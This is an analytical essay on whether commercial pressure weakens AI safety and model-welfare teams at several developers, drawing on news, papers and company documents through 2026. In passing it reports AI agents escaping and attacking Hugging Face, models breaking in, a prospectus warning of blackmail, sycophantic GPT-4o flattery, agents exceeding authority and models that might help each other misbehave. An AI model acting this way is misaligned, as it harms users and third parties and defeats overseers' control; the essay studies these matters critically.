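| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Test results, eight days after the escape | Nearly two months, until GPT-6.2 |

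Incidents prompted three of these six decisions. Test results prompted two more, but they arrived soon after an incident, when managers were probably more willing to listen. Only Anthropic's decision in April came from a warning alone.

In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release of a model that anyone could download and run, without a public failure prompting it. According to ActuIA, Altman said the company needed more time for safety tests because it couldn't take the model back after release. OpenAI also planned to give the model away, so it lost no direct sales by waiting.

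An incident can also give a warning more weight. An OpenAI researcher who worried about escaping agents had only an argument before July 2026, but could point to a real attack afterwards. Managers then had to think about angry customers, reporters and officials. If Pfeffer and Salancik are right about where power inside an organisation comes from, the evaluators' authority depends partly on public attention and could fade with it. Axios expressed a similar doubt in August, naming market pressure as one of the things that would decide how long the companies' caution lasted.

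Meta's case is harder to classify. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. He said this while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to show that companies could restrain themselves. Little is public about what Meta's tests found, who decided on the delay or what it cost.

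### What restraint cost

None of OpenAI's pauses or delays in 2026 lasted longer than about two months, and the company kept selling its older models throughout. But even a short delay can cost much more than the salaries of the people who recommended it. If GPT-6.1 would have raised OpenAI's sales by 10% from 1 October, for example, the wait until 17 November would have cost the company about $500 million at a run rate of $40 billion. The 10% is invented for illustration.

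Half a billion dollars would still be only a little over 1% of a year's revenue, and releasing a bad model also hurts the developer. OpenAI had to withdraw the GPT-4o update within days, and an agent that exceeds its authority could do far more damage to a business customer than that update's flattery did.

A much harder test would be an evaluation result that kept a company's best model off the market for a year while a rival sold one just as good. No developer has disclosed holding back a model in those circumstances. Current written rules also give evaluators the least support in that situation, because both Anthropic's and OpenAI's make allowance for what rivals do.

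The public record also leaves out decisions that nobody chose to disclose. Some managers may have overruled a warning without any visible harm, and some teams may have persuaded managers to delay a launch without outsiders knowing. A company has more reason to announce a delay than to admit that it ignored its own testers, so overruled warnings are probably harder to find. OpenAI described the doubts of its GPT-4o testers only after the public had noticed that the model was too flattering. If the flattery had been slightly milder, the public would probably never have heard about those doubts.

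## Are teams that study the welfare of AI models more exposed?

A researcher who suspects that a model is suffering cannot point to an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and no injured party can sue. Evidence about welfare teams is also limited. Nearly all of it concerns Anthropic, and much of it comes from Anthropic's own posts.

### What Anthropic has set up

Kyle Fish joined Anthropic in September 2024 as its first full-time employee working on AI welfare, according to Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher*. In April 2025, Anthropic's *Exploring model welfare* announced a research programme on whether models' welfare deserves moral consideration, what their preferences and signs of distress might mean, and which "practical, low-cost interventions" could help.

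Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had a model welfare team and other laboratories did not. The team's current size is unclear, so outsiders can't tell whether it has grown or shrunk. Related research was still going on in November, when *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured whether five companies' models acted with regard for one another's welfare. That study came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, and it is also safety research, because models that look after each other might help each other misbehave.

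Anthropic assesses its models' welfare before release, partly by interviewing them, and discusses the results in the system cards it publishes for new models. Since August 2025 it has let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users. Its usage policy has also banned "sustained and needless" cruelty towards its models since 12 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI?* The ban doesn't cover getting frustrated, writing dark fiction or testing the model.

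In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promises to interview each retiring model about its development and use and to record any preferences, but it doesn't commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to retiring models, and Anthropic provided both.

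Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. The model expressed an interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says staff review the essays but don't edit them. The company also kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers.

### Is there anyone to protect?

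In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and their co-authors urged developers to start assessing their models for morally important capacities. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* explains that, in their view, an AI system might matter for its own sake if it is conscious, meaning that it has subjective experiences, or if it has "robust agency", the ability to pursue goals through certain kinds of mental state and process. Many moral theories would consider either sufficient.

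Long, Sebo and colleagues argued that ruling out either capacity in near-future models requires great confidence in a narrow set of views on some very hard questions, though they didn't claim that the models of 2024 had either one. Experts don't show such confidence. In one survey of consciousness researchers, 67% said that machines definitely or probably could be conscious, which is a much weaker claim than saying that a chatbot is conscious.

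Anthropic supported an early project that the report drew on, and Fish co-wrote the report. The company therefore helped pay for the argument for work it now does itself, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, thinks studying the welfare of AI models is dangerous. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), he argues that consciousness probably evolved to keep living things alive and may arise only in them, whereas an AI model has no body to keep alive. He made the same case in Mint's *Why AI developers should not create systems trained to claim human attributes*, where he points out that a computer model of a hurricane doesn't damage real houses. People already struggle to contain capable AI agents, and he expects this to be much harder if developers train the agents to think they may have rights.

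The philosopher Thomas Nagel also rejects the idea of AI consciousness, arguing that a data centre has nothing physically in common with a nervous system. Science and Culture Today's *For Thomas Nagel, AI Consciousness Is “Just Ridiculous”* (2026) excerpts an interview in which he says that nothing can be good or bad for a chatbot in the way it can for a cockroach.

The main question is whether consciousness depends on what a system does or on what it is made of. Suleyman cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth in support of the second, biological view. Seth doubts that conscious AI is near or even possible, but according to Transformer he has also called it unwise to dismiss the possibility altogether. If he is right, the biological view supports keeping a welfare programme small but is a poor reason to have none.

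### Pressure to say less, and to say more

Safety teams have allies outside the company, including legislators, business customers and California's attorney general. No regulator or court yet requires a developer to ask whether its models have interests, and few customers seem to want this. By Pfeffer and Salancik's reasoning, a welfare team should have very little power, because it doesn't solve a problem that outsiders can force on the company. It depends on the goodwill of executives, much as research did at the Forensic Science Service.

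A welfare team's findings could also cost a company more than a safety team's. When a safety team finds a fault, engineers can often fix it and then sell the model. If a welfare team found that a model had interests, the problem might lie in the way the company trains, sells and switches off every model it makes. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that if people came to accept that AI was sentient, regulation, public pressure or advocacy could restrict its operations, and that it might adopt limits of its own that go beyond the law. The warning shows that the company knows its welfare researchers could reach a conclusion that costs it money, but not how likely it thinks that is, because prospectuses list almost anything that could go wrong.

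Developers also have commercial reasons to exaggerate. A company that worries about its models' feelings looks conscientious, which may help it recruit, and a chatbot that seems to have an inner life may hold users' attention longer. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* suggests another motive, that developers could escape liability for a model's actions if the law treated it as a conscious being. The article gives no source for this, and Anthropic's prospectus is evidence against the claim, since it describes recognition of sentience as a burden.

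The most profitable position for an AI company may be that nobody knows whether its models have interests. A company that is publicly uncertain gets credit for caring, while a firm conclusion that its models have interests would commit it to doing something about them. But an honest researcher would probably also report uncertainty today, so we can't tell from Anthropic's position whether money influenced it. We would learn more if the company said in advance what evidence would make it change how it trains or sells a model.

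### What the measures cost

Anthropic's measures vary in price, but none looks likely to have cost it a significant sale.

| Measure | Main cost | Benefit to the business |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the weights of retired models | Storage | Anthropic can study or sell the models again |
| Retirement interviews | Staff time | May reveal how models react to being replaced |
| Opus 3's newsletter | Staff time for weekly essays | Publicity |
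| Letting Claude end abusive conversations | A few lost conversations | Fewer abusive exchanges |
| Banning cruelty to models | Possibly a few lost users | Less abuse in records that could train later models |
| Keeping Opus 3 available | Computing power | Subscribers keep a model they like |

Keeping Opus 3 running is probably the most expensive of these. Anthropic says the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number, and it hasn't promised to keep other models running. It chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it, so it's hard to tell whether the decision was made for the model's sake or for subscribers.

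Claude can end conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to the policy announcement that Hindustan Times quotes. The announcement doesn't mention the API that other businesses use. An agent that could end conversations with a business's customers would be harder to sell. But the omission may have nothing to do with sales, since a business that builds its own product can already decide when a conversation ends.

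Some supporters of the cruelty ban don't think that Claude can suffer. Mowshowitz's *Arguments About AI Consciousness Remain Highly Motivated and At Best Overconfident* quotes Aaron Levie, a software executive, who doesn't believe AI is conscious but thinks the policy is probably sensible, because future models may learn from records of people being rude to them. A ban that also improves the product should be more likely to stay in place through a change of management than one that rests on welfare alone. Others object that concern for models competes with concern for people and animals.

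Acting on a model's preferences could be expensive. If Claude consistently objected to a kind of work that brought in 1% of Anthropic's revenue, giving up that work would cost about $810 million a year at October's run rate of $81 billion. Anthropic has said only that it thinks acting on models' preferences is worthwhile "at least when the cost of doing so is low".

This limit doesn't show that revenue has eroded the team's mandate. Anthropic was already looking for low-cost interventions when it announced the programme in April 2025, and it has added measures as its sales have grown. A charity that was equally unsure whether its models could suffer might also start with low-cost precautions. But commercial pressure can take little away from a team that has only ever been allowed to take low-cost measures. It would instead keep the team from taking more expensive ones, and outsiders would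 see this only if the evidence for model welfare became much stronger and the measures stayed low-cost.

### Asking a model that its seller has trained

Anthropic trains the model that it later interviews, so it can in effect train Claude to give more favorable answers, whereas a laboratory that tests insulation can't train the foam to get better results.

Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution that describes the model's moral status as uncertain. Suleyman calls the result circular reasoning, arguing that the training predictably makes Claude express uncertainty about its moral status, so those statements are evidence of nothing. He is largely right, and Anthropic calls interviews an imperfect way to learn what a model prefers. But denials from a model trained to deny having feelings would be no better as evidence. If developers followed Suleyman's advice, they would remove misleading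 evidence of an inner life but also make any genuine evidence harder to find.

Mowshowitz, who does take model welfare seriously, makes a similar complaint. In *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, he writes that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as though someone had trained it to answer them. He says he doesn't know what happened, that a series of shallow fixes may be to blame, and that Anthropic is investigating.

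Suppose a model gives distressed answers when staff ask about its replacement. Anthropic could change how it replaces models, or it could train the model to feel, or merely sound, calmer about it. The company says it wants to do both. Training is likely to be cheaper and also makes the product more pleasant to use. If the model then answers calmly, nobody yet knows how to tell whether it is no longer distressed or has only stopped expressing distress. Commercial pressure could therefore make a model's welfare scores misleadingly good, even if nobody intends to deceive.

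Outside assessors would help with part of this problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which is about safety and security, argues that a developer that assesses itself has a structural conflict of interest, because managers may press internal teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. The same conflict exists in welfare work, where fewer outsiders check the results. One is Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that Long runs, which interviews Claude in cooperation with Anthropic, according to *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle*. Long advises treating models' reports with caution, but thinks they are worth collecting, partly because they may mean more as models improve. An independent interviewer can ask harder questions, but the model's training has already shaped its answers. To account for that, Eleos would need to examine how Anthropic trained the model.

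### A welfare label that farms pay for

Farm animals, like AI models, can't tell an inspector much about their treatment, and the businesses that profit from them often pay for the inspection. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, has a label, RSPCA Assured, for food from farms that meet its welfare standards. Certified businesses pay licence fees, which rose from £4.3 million in 2023 to £4.9 million in 2024, according to the label's accounts (RSPCA Assured, 2024). RSPCA Assured still ran a deficit of £0.1 million. It loses income if it expels members, but it also needs shoppers to trust it.

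In June 2024 activists raised concerns about conditions on RSPCA Assured farms and called on the RSPCA to drop the scheme. The musician Brian May gave up his role at the charity over its response, saying that its leaders had "sacrificed their integrity", according to Farmers Weekly's *RSPCA Assured reviews scheme as Brian May resigns*.

The RSPCA commissioned a review from Crowe, an accountancy firm. Pig World reports that the reviewers completed 200 unannounced visits to randomly selected farms. Each species has at least 500 standards. The reviewers found 294 breaches in total, many of them minor or administrative, and 93% of the farms had fewer than five. Crowe concluded that the scheme was "operating effectively", and its findings were consistent with those of the label's ordinary inspections.

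Random, unannounced visits are good evidence about the typical farm, but the review was less independent than it sounds. By Crowe's own account, an outside auditor carried out or attended only half of the visits, and RSPCA Assured's own assessors did the rest. Crowe also didn't visit the farms where the label's assessments differed from those of the activist group Animal Rising. RSPCA Assured investigated those itself. The number of breaches is also hard to interpret because the label had no system for grading their severity, so a missing form and an untreated injury could each count as one breach.

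Crowe made 20 recommendations, including a grading system and a faster response to concerns. The Grocer reports that the RSPCA agreed to carry them all out and to increase investigations from one a year to three or four. Sherwood, representing the charity, argued that without it there would be "a race to the bottom" in standards. Civil Society's *RSPCA’s adverts cleared by watchdog after investigation* reports that the advertising regulator rejected complaints about the charity's adverts, saying it had seen no evidence of widespread breaches.

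RSPCA Assured told the public that the review showed it was making a real difference to millions of animals' lives. The visits could not establish that, because they measured whether farms followed the label's standards, and animals can live badly on a farm that follows every rule if the rules are too weak. The charity argues that its farms are better than ordinary ones, which may well be true. The case contains no proof that fees distorted any inspection, but it shows how a body that sells reassurance can turn a finding about compliance into a claim about welfare.

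Anthropic has a greater conflict of interest than the label does, because it writes the welfare standards, carries out most of the assessments and owns the models. Few outsiders can watch a model's training the way activists can film inside a barn. Reviewers like Crowe could visit Anthropic and confirm that it had stored the weights and held the interviews, but they would have no accepted way to tell whether either had benefited Claude.

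## Do developers that depend less on sales protect these teams better?

What outsiders know about AI developers doesn't fit the idea that safety teams do best at the companies that need customers least, and in some respects it is closer to the reverse. If the idea were right, Anthropic's teams would be among the weakest, since customers covered about 96% of its operating costs in the first half of 2026. Google DeepMind's would be stronger, because Alphabet can pay its bills from advertising. Safe Superintelligence's would be the strongest, because the company had nothing to sell when journalists last reported on it.

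### How many people work on safety?

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) tried to count the safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies wouldn't give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. Glass.ai found 373 people working full time on safety, about 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of her March column. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

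The estimate could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included some people who may do little safety work, such as temporary fellows and outsiders who report software bugs for a reward, but it would have missed anyone without a public profile. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too low, but none offered better ones. Anthropic added that safety was part of all its key teams.

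Taken at face value, the numbers show a larger share of safety staff at Anthropic than at the other three laboratories. Olson (2026) gave Anthropic's size a month earlier as roughly 2,000 employees, which would make safety staff about 6% of the total. The other three laboratories would have had 254 safety staff among some 9,000 employees, or just under 3%.

However, the comparison with Google is shaky. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short commentary on the column, puts OpenAI's safety staff at about 200 and xAI's at two or three, which would leave only about 50 for Google DeepMind. Five months later, journalists reported that a single DeepMind team had about 90 people. Either Glass.ai missed many of them or it didn't count their work as safety, so Anthropic's lead over Google may be much smaller than it looks.

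### Anthropic under commercial pressure

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. He had joined in August 2023 and wanted work that better reflected his values, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*. In his farewell letter, he wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" and mentioned constant pressures to set aside what matters most.

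NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* points out that Sharma left after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, but in his letter he named no decision that had gone against his team. He said he had seen the same difficulty in himself and in society, and the peril he warned of included several crises besides AI. The letter is good evidence that a senior safety researcher felt under pressure at Anthropic, but it gives little reason to think that the pressure came from sales or that his team lost anything.

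Amodei was more explicit about money when he spoke to Dwarkesh Patel that month. He said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and made this harder for itself with "all this safety stuff". Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying to keep its "10x revenue curve going". Its run rate was then $14 billion, so another tenfold year would take it to $140 billion, and a second to $1.4 trillion. A company trying to keep growing at that rate won't feel less commercial pressure as it gets richer.

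Anthropic's staff may also be shifting towards sales. Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI, found that in a year, sales and related jobs rose from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. An advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, so these figures are better evidence of the companies' plans than of who works there. They also don't show whether either company was hiring fewer safety researchers.

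Anthropic's prospectus uses the phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times but gives investors no assurance that the company will achieve that purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the document plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write prospectuses to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of how managers treat their researchers. Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, The Indian Express reports.

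### Google's money didn't buy its researchers more freedom

Google restricted its own researchers before it had a chatbot to sell. In December 2020 it forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. Google said that the paper ignored relevant research and that Gebru had resigned. It dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, two months later.

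DeepMind tightened its publication rules once it faced serious competition. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A former researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* said the company now "cares more about product" and less about releasing research for the public good.

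Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers said DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Holding back the OpenAI work is odd if the aim was simply to make Google look good. According to Berkowitz's summary, DeepMind responds that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year and that early review saves researchers from wasting time on papers they can't release. Much of the restricted research wasn't about safety, so the restrictions are evidence about researchers' freedom in general.

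Google was also slow to publish safety information about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it made available in March 2025. Its first report, six pages long, came out three weeks later. British lawmakers complained in August that this broke a promise Google had made at an international summit. Fortune (2025) reports that they also objected to Google's refusal to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind defended its reporting. Alphabet could easily have afforded to delay the model for three weeks while its staff finished the document.

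A dispute over military work shows how little influence some of Google's researchers had. In April 2026 about 600 employees asked Google's leaders to stay out of classified military projects, but Google signed a contract with the Pentagon. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June. He wrote that senior managers had insisted Google wouldn't sign, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Two more researchers, Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori, resigned over military work in October.

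Google says its agreements set conditions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Mowshowitz argues in *AI #166* that the contract has no exceptions that work in practice, and that Google, without a deadline or visible pressure, also agreed to change or remove safety barriers on request. Anthropic had refused to relax its limits on military use a few weeks earlier, although it relied far more on its customers than Google did.

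In August 2026 Google decided to move DeepMind's roughly 90-person AI responsibility team into its global affairs department. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that this brought the team closer to the company's lobbyists. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to find risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes a similar fear, that the team would lose access.

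Google's decision to move the team into global affairs has some merit, because that department doesn't have to finish a model by a certain date. But its job includes defending Google in public, so its managers have their own reason to dislike bad news. OpenAI moved its risk specialists closer to the engineers that summer, while Google moved its team further away, and people worried about both changes. Where the team sits in the company matters less than whether it still sees models early and can delay them.

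Google also kept a lifetime ban on criticism in some British employees' contracts after OpenAI dropped comparable exit terms in 2024. Kirsch published the Google clause in October 2026, and dozens of staff discussed it on an internal message board, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. A Google executive then told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left. Google removed the lifetime restriction for new hires but didn't say whether it would amend existing contracts. British law voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, such as a report of a danger to health, but an employee may not want to test that in court.

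Three leaders of DeepMind's safety research, Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, wrote in August 2024 that their safety and alignment teams had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Alphabet may well have funded more researchers while its managers allowed them less freedom.

### Microsoft and Meta closed teams they could afford

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's AI principles. It had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording of a 2022 meeting, a Microsoft executive told the team that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly. Platformer reported in March 2023 that Microsoft had laid off the remaining members during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

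This is unusually direct evidence that commercial haste led to a team's closure, and Microsoft could have afforded to keep its seven members indefinitely. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set its rules. In 2024, Microsoft said that more than 400 people worked on responsible AI, over half of them full time. So it probably expanded this work overall while closing the team that worked most closely with product designers.

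Meta gets almost all its revenue from advertising, and for years it gave its Llama models away. It disbanded its Responsible Innovation team, which looked for possible harms from new products, in September 2022. In November 2023 it broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative AI. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development there.

Later reports suggest that Meta's remaining checks were weak or under pressure. NPR reported in May 2025 that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of privacy and other risks. In August, Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. The company confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages after Reuters asked about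 them. Even without selling chatbots, Meta had a commercial reason to want people to spend more time talking to them, because it sells advertising.

### Two developers with few sales or none

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, lived mainly on investors' money before SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired it in February 2026. Bloomberg reported that it had revenue of about $107 million in the third quarter of 2025 and a net loss of $1.46 billion. If sales were the main threat to safety teams, xAI's should have been fairly secure.

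xAI missed its own deadline for a finished safety framework in May 2025, and in July it released Grok 4 without a safety report. In January 2026, after users had made Grok produce sexualised images of real people, CNN reported that three members of the company's small safety team had left. A former employee told The Verge the next month that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. That is one anonymous opinion, but it fits the other evidence. Former staff also said that Musk regarded many safety restrictions as censorship.

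Ilya Sutskever went much further in trying to avoid commercial pressure. After leaving OpenAI, he co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. The company said it would build only a safe superintelligence and that its business model would insulate its work from short-term commercial pressure. It raised about $3 billion in its first year. Daniel Gross, one of its three founders, left for Meta in mid-2025.

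By November 2025, Safe Superintelligence still had no product and had published almost nothing about its research or how it would decide that a model was safe. Sutskever told Patel that month that he might release something earlier than planned, partly so that people could see what powerful AI was like. The company's researchers have no launch date to meet, but outsiders have no evidence that this has made their work better.

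| Developer | Main source of money | A documented loss or limit | A sign of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales of its models | Dropped its pledge to pause, February 2026 | About 119 safety staff, by an outside estimate |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's advertising | Stricter publication rules, 2025 | Safety research teams grew in 2023 and 2024 |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Closed its ethics and society team, 2023 | Over 400 people on responsible AI in 2024 |
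| Meta | Advertising | Closed or broke up two teams, 2022 and 2023 | Delayed a Muse model, 2026 |
| xAI | Investors, then SpaceX | Three safety staff left by January 2026 | None known |
| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | None known | No product launches to meet |

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded several developers in July 2025. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and xAI and Meta each a D. The two companies that relied most on selling AI did best. But the grades depended heavily on what companies published, so a developer with thorough documentation and weak practices could score better than it should.

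### What the companies choose to study

Researchers can also gauge safety work by counting published papers, without asking the companies. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published since January 2022. They also considered whether each kind of research would improve a company's products, protect its reputation or satisfy regulators. They identified three kinds that had few or no papers and that companies had little reason to pursue. Two of these were multi-agent safety, which studies the risks when many AI systems interact, and the deliberate creation of misaligned models to study how they go wrong.

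Since then Anthropic has published several studies of deliberately misaligned models, and its fellows have examined how models treat one another. The company's growing sales evidently didn't prevent that research, although the findings may have become more commercially useful as customers began running groups of agents.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss et al., 2025) covered Meta and Microsoft as well. It found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. The study also found large gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features.

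Research on addictive features could embarrass any company whose income depends on people using its products, whether through subscriptions or advertising. Companies also have innocent reasons to leave some safety research unpublished, such as keeping it from attackers. A count of published papers doesn't show whether managers suppressed a study or nobody did it.

### Public institutes that sell nothing

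Governments have set up evaluation teams that don't depend on customers. The UK created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the US announced its own at the same time. Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, and wouldn't work on bias or freedom of speech. It also added a team on criminal misuse. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been its focus from the start, which is largely accurate. The institute kept testing models and in July 2025 announced £15 million for alignment research, so its work changed less than one might expect from the new name.

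The American institute faced more disruption. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind much of his predecessor's AI policy, and the institute's director left the next month. Wired reported in March that new instructions to the institute's research partners had dropped references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and included a request for work on "ideological bias". In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It was still responsible for testing for cyber and biological risks, but it also had to assess foreign models and oppose foreign regulation that the government considered burdensome.

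Politics may also have affected who runs CAISI. In spring 2026 the AI researcher Collin Burns came close to leading it, and Mowshowitz thought he would have been excellent. Researchers at a public institute may not depend on sales, but an election can change their jobs within weeks.

These remits shifted towards security more than they shrank. Ministers and officials chose to remove questions of fairness, and no customer was involved. The institutes also rely on developers for access to unreleased models. By Emerson's definition of power, this reliance gives developers some influence over the institutes, because a company that dislikes a public report could be less helpful next time.

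### Competition, bosses and politics

Competition explains more of these cases than dependence on sales does. Microsoft wanted to use OpenAI's models before its rivals caught up, and DeepMind tightened its publication rules to stop competitors from benefiting. xAI hurried out new models when it had few customers. The two explanations are hard to separate for Anthropic because it competes for customers. But developers also compete for researchers, prestige and a place in a future market, as Meta did by releasing its Llama models for free.

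Investor pressure is a weaker explanation for Google and Meta. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control most at Alphabet, so outside shareholders couldn't have ordered either company to close or move a team. Investors in Safe Superintelligence accepted a plan with no early products. They may grow impatient, but they invested without setting the deadlines that people often expect from investors.

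The simplest explanation for how xAI treats its safety staff is Musk himself. If a company's owner thinks safety staff mostly censor its product, a richer parent company or more patient investors won't help those staff. Leaders' personal choices matter at more cautious companies too. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI partly because they wanted to put more weight on safety, and they have run Anthropic ever since.

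Rapid growth can dilute a safety team with newcomers, but it can't explain why Microsoft closed its team while cutting jobs. Ordinary reorganisation is a more plausible explanation there and at Google. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* reports that Google reassigned most of the scientists who wrote the original AlphaFold papers in the year to July 2026. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and it won DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a Nobel Prize. If Google was reassigning such prominent scientists, it may not have singled out the responsibility team a month later.

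Political pressure is the best explanation for the changes at CAISI, and it may partly explain Google's military contract. The defence secretary had just punished Anthropic for refusing similar terms, so Google's leaders could see that they might be punished too if they refused, even if nobody threatened them.

Six developers are too few to separate all these causes, however careful the analysis. Even if we could rank the six exactly by their dependence on sales and by how badly they treated their safety teams, the two rankings would have to match almost perfectly, with at most two pairs of neighbours swapped, for the link to be statistically significant by the usual standard. In practice, the companies supply many of the figures themselves, and they define safety work differently.

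Nobody assigned the companies their funding at random either, whereas Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned payment rules to factories in Gujarat. People who care about safety chose to found or join Anthropic, so its teams might have been even stronger if donations had funded it. Comparing Anthropic with itself over time avoids part of this problem, because the founders stayed the same while revenue went from covering a small part of operating costs in 2024 to nearly all of them in 2026. This comparison would be much more informative if the company published how many safety staff it had each year and how much computing power they had.

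### Does safety sell?

Amodei argues that businesses want controllable models, which would explain how Anthropic's sales and safety teams could grow together. He told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between safety research and models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from just over 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) lists the drug makers Pfizer and Novo Nordisk and the airline United among Anthropic's customers. Such companies must follow strict rules, and an erratic model would embarrass them.

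Those figures show that businesses like Claude, but they may like it because it writes good code. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because customers were disappointed with the practical quality of its recent models while OpenAI and others did better. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face at the start of that quarter, so buyers who put safety first would be expected to move towards Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models in the same month.

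The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two business customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If that is right, one of the largest buyers of Claude also owns xAI, and SpaceX is unlikely to have chosen Claude for the quality of Anthropic's safety research.

Customers can reward only the safety they notice, and they rarely see whether a developer has tested for dangers to other people. Some harms to users are also hard to notice. Anthropic admits in its prospectus that the effects of regular use on mental health and cognitive development "are not yet fully understood". People who enjoy Claude at home and recommend it at work bring in business customers long before anyone could measure these effects.

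Amodei's two remarks about safety can therefore both be true. Safety work that makes a model more reliable helps to sell it, while the other "safety stuff" makes business harder. A developer that funds only the first kind could honestly advertise its safety research and still neglect the public's safety.

Dubach expects safety to become a handicap as less careful rivals overtake Anthropic's models. That hadn't happened by November 2026, when Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that OpenAI's newest model was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of ability and slightly behind it on another. Safety hadn't stopped Anthropic from keeping up, though this doesn't show that safety helped.

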